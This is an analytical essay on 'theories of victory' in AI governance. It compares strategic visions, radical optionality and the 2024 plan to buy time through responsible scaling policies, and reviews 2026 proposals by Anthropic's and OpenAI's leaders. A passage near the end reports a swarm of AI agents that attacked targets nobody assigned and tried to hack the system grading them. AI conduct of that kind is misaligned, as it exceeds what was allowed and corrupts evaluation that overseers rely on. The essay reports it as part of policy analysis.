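9. take cross-cutting measures that support several of the other subgoals.

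An official could use the list as a checklist, comparing the EU's AI Act with it to find any subgoal that has no law behind it, then looking up what experts have recommended. But a theory of victory also needs a reason to believe that reaching the goals would be enough. Sorting measures by purpose doesn't supply that reason, and neither did the broad approval of 50 practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The ninth subgoal is a group of measures that would not fit neatly under the others, rather than a goal.

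Merging everyone's recommendations also hides conflicts that the IAPS comparison shows. For example, more government control helps a plan for a national project but may ruin one that depends on keeping power dispersed. The writer drew arrows between subgoals that depend on one another and hoped to map the dependencies between individual measures later, which might expose some of these conflicts. The writer acknowledged that the taxonomy has gaps and focuses on mainstream recommendations, and that people will probably disagree over how to carry them out, but argued that experts already agree on enough basic measures for governments to begin.

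### Policies that suit several futures

All these comparisons encourage a search for policies that work whatever happens. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends twenty policy options for Europe that performed well in all five of its scenarios. Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, makes only two clear recommendations for the United States. Marsh found that some proposals looked great until one traced their effects through a scenario.

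Europe and the United States have different needs, so both counts, twenty and two, could be right. But the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the test. CFG used the same five scenarios to find its options and to test them. Options devised for five futures will tend to do well in those five, so a better test would use a sixth future that their designers had not considered.

A related approach treats uncertainty as the reason for a policy. Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (not the Bullock at Convergence) calls it "radical optionality". Bullock and co-author Christoph Winter want governments to avoid over-regulating AI for now while building up the institutions they would need to regulate transformative systems competently. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* bases this proposal on several assumptions, including that transformative AI is possible, that governments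 will inevitably oversee a technology so important to national security, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build.

If those assumptions hold, the plan prepares for a treaty, a national project or closely regulated companies without choosing between them now. But it does not leave every vision equally open, because a government with expert staff and legal powers over AI could more easily take control of the industry than one without them. That matters to anyone whose main fear is concentrated power. And if transformative AI arrived within a year or two, the government might still lack the institutions the plan calls for.

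A policy that suits every vision can also be too weak to achieve any of them. Suppose an American-led plan needs good security, a long lead and a competent government project, while a treaty needs good security, reliable inspections and Chinese consent. If each requirement has an independent 20% chance of being met, each plan has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% chance of success. Raising the chance of good security to 90% would increase each plan's chance to only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6%. Raising all three requirements of one plan to 90% would give that plan a 73% chance, but this requires choosing a plan first.

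Security is still a sensible place to begin, since it more than quadruples either plan's chance of success and people can work on it before they agree on a plan. It would be a mistake to skip the remaining steps because they are controversial. Delaney and colleagues allow for those steps by discussing both objectives that nearly all visions share and objectives whose value depends on the vision.

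### Victory as course material

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, "The Proposal Landscape", includes about three hours of resources under the heading "Visions of Victory". Students first read the essay on radical optionality, then use the IAPS report to place it among the nine visions by considering where it falls between private and government control, and between centralised and distributed development. They can compare it with IAPS's ratings for takeover, war, concentration of power and feasibility. Finally, they read the part of the report about policies worth pursuing whichever vision they hold.

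Radical optionality is harder to place on that map than a national project. It calls for more government capacity but postpones the decision about how far to use it, so it has no fixed position on either axis. The map suits plans with a settled goal better than plans for choosing one later.

Another reading, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the same method to five American governance proposals. BlueDot Impact asks students what each proposal assumes about who decides, who takes part and whether the mechanism would work. These questions are more concrete than the choice among nine visions, and can reveal flaws that are easy to miss when a vision is appealing. For example, a licensing scheme may fit a good theory of victory but still fail because the regulator cannot tell which models are dangerous.

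Katzke and Bullock's 2024 post, the best-known attempt to define a theory of victory for AI, is an optional resource, so a student can finish "Visions of Victory" without reading it. Part of *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is also optional. Its policies are close to those of radical optionality, although its forecast for AI is very different, and BlueDot asks students where the two disagree. Their current recommendations may not reveal the disagreement, because supporters of both could back the same new institutions today and disagree only when a government had to decide whether AI had become dangerous enough to justify using them.

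## Whether the term improved planning

Katzke and Bullock argued for theories of victory in a June 2024 post for Convergence Analysis. They claimed that planning for one good outcome is easier than avoiding many separate dangers, and that groups that state their theories can find out when they are working against each other. These claims match the distinction Maas had drawn in 2022 between clarity and coherence. Both could be true even if the term had not improved anyone's planning.

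### One outcome or many dangers

The first claim rests on an analogy with chess. New players often fall into traps in the opening. Instead of learning to avoid each one, they can learn a system such as the London and put their pieces in the same places almost whatever the opponent does. Katzke and Bullock argue that pursuing a theory of victory might similarly be easier than dealing with each threat from AI separately, and that an easier plan might be more likely to succeed.

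A chess player controls all of their own pieces, but nobody controls all the companies and governments that a theory of victory depends on. Completing the London System only gets a player safely out of the opening. The post begins with different advice from the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca, who told players to study endings first because they can master them separately from the rest of the game. That is harder to do for transformative AI, because nobody has yet seen how its arrival ends, while chess players can replay the same ending thousands of times.

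Existential security means that the risk from AI is negligible, so anyone who aims for it still has to deal with loss of control, misuse and every other serious danger. Naming that goal helps only when one measure removes several dangers together. A successful moratorium would do so, because nobody can misuse or lose control of a system that nobody has built. Under defensive acceleration, vaccines, software patches and alignment techniques would still have to be developed separately.

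Suppose there are four dangers, and a separate measure against each has an independent 80% chance of working. The chance of stopping all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. A moratorium that would stop all four if it succeeded is the better plan if its chance of success is 50%, and the worse one if its chance is 30%. It is easier to describe in either case, so ease of planning is a poor guide to which plan will work.

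Katzke and Bullock also weaken their claim by asking for a robust theory, which they expect to be a set of conditional plans. Katzke's earlier example had nine scenarios, so a planner might need up to nine plans. Preparing them would be much like memorising a reply to each of a chess opponent's openings, which the London System was supposed to make unnecessary.

In a footnote, they add that one could equally speak of a portfolio of theories, and that the distinction isn't important. But the distinction matters a good deal for coherence. Under a conditional plan, people might pursue a moratorium if alignment proves hard and cooperation among developers if it proves easy, so they have to recognise which is true. With a portfolio, they pursue both at once, and one may damage the other.

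*Foundational beliefs* (April 2026), a post on AI safety strategy, favours a portfolio of strategies because the future could go in many directions. It also criticises plans that depend on an idealised government instead of the existing one, and cites the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as a reason to doubt strategies built on regulation or nationalisation. People who work backward from a good outcome are especially likely to make this mistake, because they can imagine whatever government the outcome requires.

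The claim about clarity therefore holds for some end states and fails for others. Katzke and Bullock support it only with the analogy. Researchers could test it by asking one group of planners to start from a list of threats and another to start from an end state. Reviewers would then count the gaps in each plan without knowing which group wrote it.

### Plans that work against each other

The claim about coherence has better support. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the Convergence Analysis post, the reader who favoured an AI leviathan pointed out that many steps toward defensive acceleration would make that outcome harder to reach. This began the follow-up work Katzke and Bullock had asked for on which theories were compatible.

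People can find such conflicts only if the theories are specific. A plan to muddle through rules out almost nothing, so it conflicts with almost no other plan. People also need to know which plans others are actually following. Katzke and Bullock encourage groups to make their theories public "when appropriate", but that exception could keep the most dangerous ones private. A company that meant to impose an AI leviathan would have good reason to keep its plan secret, since rivals and governments might act first to stop it.

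Knowing about a conflict doesn't end it, either. The reader wanted people to abandon defensive acceleration for now, but there is no evidence that anyone did. A funder that supports both sides has the strongest reason to care about the conflict. If it gives $1 million to each of two campaigns, and each cancels half of the other's effect, it gets $1 million worth of progress for $2 million.

Planners can also discover conflicts before anyone has written a full theory. Maas found several in 2022 by comparing slogans. The comparison showed that backing one developer would make a joint programme harder, but not how much harder or whether the joint programme had a chance anyway.

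### Planning without past failures to study

One commenter on Katzke and Bullock's post rejected the whole approach, arguing that military theories of victory come from studying what has failed in past wars. AI has no such record, the commenter said, so the post could offer only a few strategies that were not very well thought out.

This is partly wrong about the military. When Gray complained in 1979 that the United States had no theory of victory for a nuclear war, no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. Gray still wanted a theory because a president might have to make decisions without a precedent. Planners in AI governance are in much the same position.

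They also have more failures to study than the commenter acknowledged, if they look at the parts of a plan. Bohr's attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race failed because one powerful leader opposed it. Countries have struggled to restrict fossil fuels even though experts broadly agree that they cause harm. Both cases are relevant to a moratorium, although neither involved a technology that might escape its makers' control.

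Human extinction would leave nobody to study what went wrong, unlike a lost war, which historians can examine because some people survived it. That is a good reason to have less confidence in any complete theory of victory, and to test its steps individually while people can still recover from mistakes.

The commenter's narrower objections were stronger. They asked how the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly when Soviet spies had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and argued that attackers always have the advantage in software. The reply was that the Soviet Union still needed a few years to build a bomb, and that Russell's plan relied on coercion during those years, so it didn't require preventing espionage. A country with transformative AI might also use it to protect its own secrets. The commenter answered that no plan to contain such a technology can ignore espionage.

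Both sides have a point, because the outcome depends on timing. Perhaps a determined thief can break into any network eventually, but the leading country only needs to protect its secrets until it can enforce the monopoly. If that takes a year and a rival can steal the model within six months, the plan fails. The argument became this precise because Katzke and Bullock had written down a sequence of steps, so even a critic who thought the method useless could identify a weak step and attack it.

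### A new name for strategy

A milder criticism is that the field merely renamed an old idea. In its notes on the post, BlueDot Impact calls a theory of victory "similar to what we want from a strategy", though perhaps less action-oriented.

This is largely right as a point about definitions. If Katzke and Bullock's definition were presented as a definition of "strategy", an officer trained to think in ends, ways and means would find little missing. The end state corresponds to the ends, and the path to it corresponds to the ways. Their definition includes a strategy within the theory of victory, so the broader term adds only the end state, which a military strategy should already have.

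The remark about action fits how people used the term better than it fits Katzke and Bullock's definition, which requires a theory to prescribe action. Even so, they do not specify who should build the AI leviathan they describe. By December 2024, Convergence Analysis was putting most of its practical advice under "strategy" and keeping "theory of victory" for end states and broad pathways.

A new name can still be useful if it prompts people to ask a question they had been leaving out. Many theories of change in AI governance had stopped at "less risk", and asking for a theory of victory is a way of asking what comes after that. The charge of relabelling therefore holds only if people kept asking the same questions and making the same decisions after they adopted the term.

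### Four tests of real use

The documented cases can be checked for evidence that the term led someone to notice a missing end state, recognize a conflict between strategies, change a decision about funding or research, or revise a plan when the facts changed.

| Test | Documented cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing end state | The forum question about farmed animals brought out many strategies but no agreed goal | Passed |
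| Conflict between strategies | The LessWrong reader on defensive acceleration; Aird on export controls; IAPS on a larger American lead | Passed |
| Changed decision | Convergence Analysis organised research around the concept; Open Philanthropy paid for a survey that asked for theories of victory | Passed for research on a small scale; no evidence found for grants |
| Revision | Maas agreed to list evidence that should change people's minds; Rethink Priorities considered a second survey | No completed revision found |

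The term most clearly helped in the farmed-animal discussion, where the questioner used it to ask for exactly what was missing. It is less clear that the term led people to notice conflicts between plans. Aird used theories of victory to explain how export controls might help one plan and hurt another, but Muehlhauser had described a similar problem with regulation in 2020 without the term. IAPS put "victory" in a subtitle but used the term "strategic visions" in its comparison.

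The survey is also limited evidence that the term changed a decision. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which intermediate goals to fund, and might have commissioned much the same questionnaire without the newer phrase. The research at Convergence Analysis is better evidence, since the concept shaped what its staff wrote about for the rest of 2024. But this shows only an effect on one think tank's publications, not that a government or company acted on them.

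A lack of evidence that the term influenced grants doesn't show that it had no influence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the term influenced at least one grant. If such an influence had only a 20% chance of leaving a public record, finding no record should lower their estimate to about 44%. Forum debates happen in public, so a lack of evidence there is more informative. If an influence on those debates had a 90% chance of leaving a trace, finding none should lower the same initial estimate to about 9%.

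Evidence of no effect would have to be more direct, such as a decision made before the term was available. For example, MIRI's plan already had an end state and a chain of steps in 2017, so that structure didn't come from the term. MIRI gave up that plan after rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022, when "theory of victory" had barely appeared in writing about AI governance. This shows that people could build and revise such plans without the term, though others may still have benefited from it.

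### The 2024 plan, two years later

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from early 2026, gives the most detailed account of a plan that events made obsolete. Its author had helped write a blog post proposing responsible scaling policies, which are companies' promises to stop building more capable models if tests find dangers they cannot yet handle. The author asked whether a catastrophe from AI had become likely and was now beyond the AI safety community's control.

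The author's answer was no, but many people's plan from mid-2024 had gone badly. That plan for "victory" had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through conditional promises by AI companies and rules based on red lines. A less favoured option was to get many months ahead in the race and use the lead for safety work.
2. Build AI that can do useful research, and keep it aligned or under control. The methods could be improvised, since they had to work only on systems able to double or triple research productivity.
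3. Use the AI's work to find the technical and policy solutions that would make superintelligence go well.

One commenter thought this plan belonged to people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and did not represent the whole field. Others in the field had been trying to keep different plans going. Another commenter objected to the definition of losing, because someone else might still be able to prevent a catastrophe that was outside this community's control. Victory is ambiguous in the same way, because it may depend on people who have never read the plan.

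The third step had to produce the end state, but in the author's view it received the least effort, and many people hoped to "wing it". Katzke and Bullock published their call for explicit end states at about the time this plan was current. It is unclear whether the people following the plan read it, but it evidently didn't lead them to fill the gap.

The second and third posts assess how the plan held up. The table separates the four assumptions the author listed from other conditions the plan needed.

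| Assumption or condition | Listed in the account of the plan? | How it looked in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate halt is infeasible, but there may be enough political will for conditional promises to pause | Yes | Promises by individual companies seemed unlikely to hold |
| Researchers lack the time or ability to solve alignment without AI's help | Yes | Ambitious research had mostly not paid off, which fits the assumption |
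| Fairly weak AI can do useful work under improvised safeguards | Yes | Such methods had worked further than some expected |
| People can specify the problems well enough to give them to AI | Yes | Not judged directly |
| There is enough time | No | Nearly full automation of coding by 2028 was possible |
| The US government will tolerate safety policy | Only in part | The administration opposed it and had antagonised allies |
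| The safety community can act independently of any one company | No | Anthropic employed most of its talent, by the author's estimate |

The clearest example is the failure of voluntary promises. According to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, many companies wrote policies much weaker than Anthropic's, often with no mention of ending a model's deployment. xAI had plausibly already broken its policy. Anthropic, which pioneered these policies with the testing organisation METR, had made its policy substantially less strict. A plan that relied on such policies to gain time had therefore lost much of its first step.

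Most of the other bad news concerned conditions that the author's list of assumptions had left out or only partly covered. Writing assumptions down doesn't help much if people omit the ones they take for granted. Readers disputed some of the bad news, including the claim that the safety community had no real existence outside Anthropic. One reader called that claim an exaggeration, and another thought it was false for governance and policy but plausible for technical work.

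The third part of *Have we already lost?* also found reasons for hope. American voters were sceptical of AI, government safety institutes had survived, and Anthropic had become competitive despite having less computing power. Nobody had seen AI systems deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work, either. This last point looked less reassuring later in 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them.

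The series comes closest to passing the fourth test. It gives the old plan, its assumptions and the evidence against them, and promises a new plan for the following day. But the author reconstructed the old plan in 2026 from an understanding of what people thought in 2024, and hindsight may have made it neater. A list written in 2024 would have been better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit later events. The author also put "victory" in quotation marks and otherwise wrote of plans and "theories of change", so credit for the revision belongs to the habit of spelling out a plan rather than to the term "theory of victory".

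### Does "Path to Victory" contain a plan?

Another LessWrong author, a co-organiser of the 2026 Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, used the word "victory" more prominently but described the outcome in less detail. The proposed strategy, "Path to Victory", was meant for a community that no central authority could direct. A few people would take responsibility for the whole problem. Everyone else would do one thing well, be honest about what they were not covering, and produce work that others could build on.

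A commenter who couldn't see a plan in the post quoted an assessment by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which described the post as advice on how a community should organise itself. According to the assessment, someone could follow all of the advice and still have no idea what to do about AI risk, whereas a proposal for a pause at least specifies what should happen and why.

The post's author conceded that "meta-plan" was a bit more precise, but thought the distinction broke down on closer inspection. Success might depend as much on how people work together as on the details of what they do. A group could also start with a meta-plan and develop it into a concrete strategy, which might take more work but give better results.

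By the military standard, the critic is right. The post makes part of a causal claim, that honest division of labour will leave fewer important jobs undone. It describes no end state because the author assumes that people already agree enough about the problem to cooperate, and thinks exact agreement might make it easier to neglect something important. One of the AI-generated criticisms the author published with the post disputes this assumption. People who fear misuse may want AI companies to be more secretive, while people who fear concentrated power may want them to be more open, so building blocks for one group can be obstacles for the other.

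The author's reply is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. In a note to the post, the author borrows a distinction between walls, which get better with each added block, and bridges, which are useless until they are complete. If safety work is like a wall, people can contribute without agreeing on a finished design. An international treaty is more like a bridge, because its parts are worth little until somebody has designed the whole. Inspectors, for example, can achieve little if nobody has agreed on what they may inspect.

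### What company leaders proposed in 2026

Amodei's September essay called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when researchers could learn little about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and because the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He thought that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models became critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. He revised his position in response to new facts and said what they were, as the fourth test requires.

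The essay sets out a three-step path. AI companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why other companies might follow. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This causal claim takes the form the Modern War Institute recommends, with an action, a response from the other side and a reason for the response. The November essay also proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded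 evaluators, the pace of development, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but argues that Anthropic, by staying near the front, encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. If those practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify encouraging rivals to move faster.

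The end state is much less definite than the path. Amodei writes that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small", and he doesn't say for how long. If the risks stayed that small, the result would be existential security, but two years would be only a good start. He opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what leading would mean, in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. These questions are about a missing end state, and Bauschard didn't need a special term to ask them.

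In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour how its plan would end. In this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use its lead for alignment research, before completing an intelligence explosion and gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, but also one of very few fully developed plans for reaching existential security. A central objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month, whereas the 2024 plan called for many months.

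Katzke and Bullock wanted this kind of mapping, in which researchers identify the implicit theories of different groups. But Amodei denies that his approach means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23's version may be a better guide to what Anthropic will do, or it may attribute to the company a plan that nobody there has adopted. It would be easier to tell if Anthropic stated explicitly what end state it wants.

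On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, came closer to describing a lasting condition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, whose title states its aim. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In Carlsmith's terms, they would accept Safety without Benefits if they couldn't have both.

The path has two principles. There should be changing limits on how far AI may exceed people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety and alignment grew and as people became more capable.

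In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of having no limits at all. A limit that can always rise does set no final ceiling. But a developer that could never demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop at the current threshold, provided someone else judged the demonstration and could enforce the result. If each company judged its own safeguards, Downes would be right in practice.

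The choice of measure raises a similar problem. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity threshold would limit one aspect of a model's ability, but somebody would still have to show that people can control every model the threshold allows.

Both companies' leaders describe their aims in other language. Amodei writes of a "theory of change", which he says has stayed the same since Anthropic's founding, and Altman and Brockman write of a "core belief". Leaders can therefore set out an aim and a path without calling them a theory of victory. But the concept may still have influenced them. Karnofsky, who wrote some of the field's early success stories, was working at Anthropic by 2025, and people can pick up an idea from colleagues without adopting its name. All three leaders were also writing for the public and governments, and in a debate about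 China the word "victory" could easily suggest a victory over China.

Amodei, Altman and Brockman all talk about slowing down, but their aims differ. Amodei wants more time mainly for progress on alignment, so a reliable solution would remove much of his reason for delay. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, so for them the same solution would justify loosening the limit but not removing it. If researchers solved alignment, the two companies could agree on that and still disagree about whether to build the next model.
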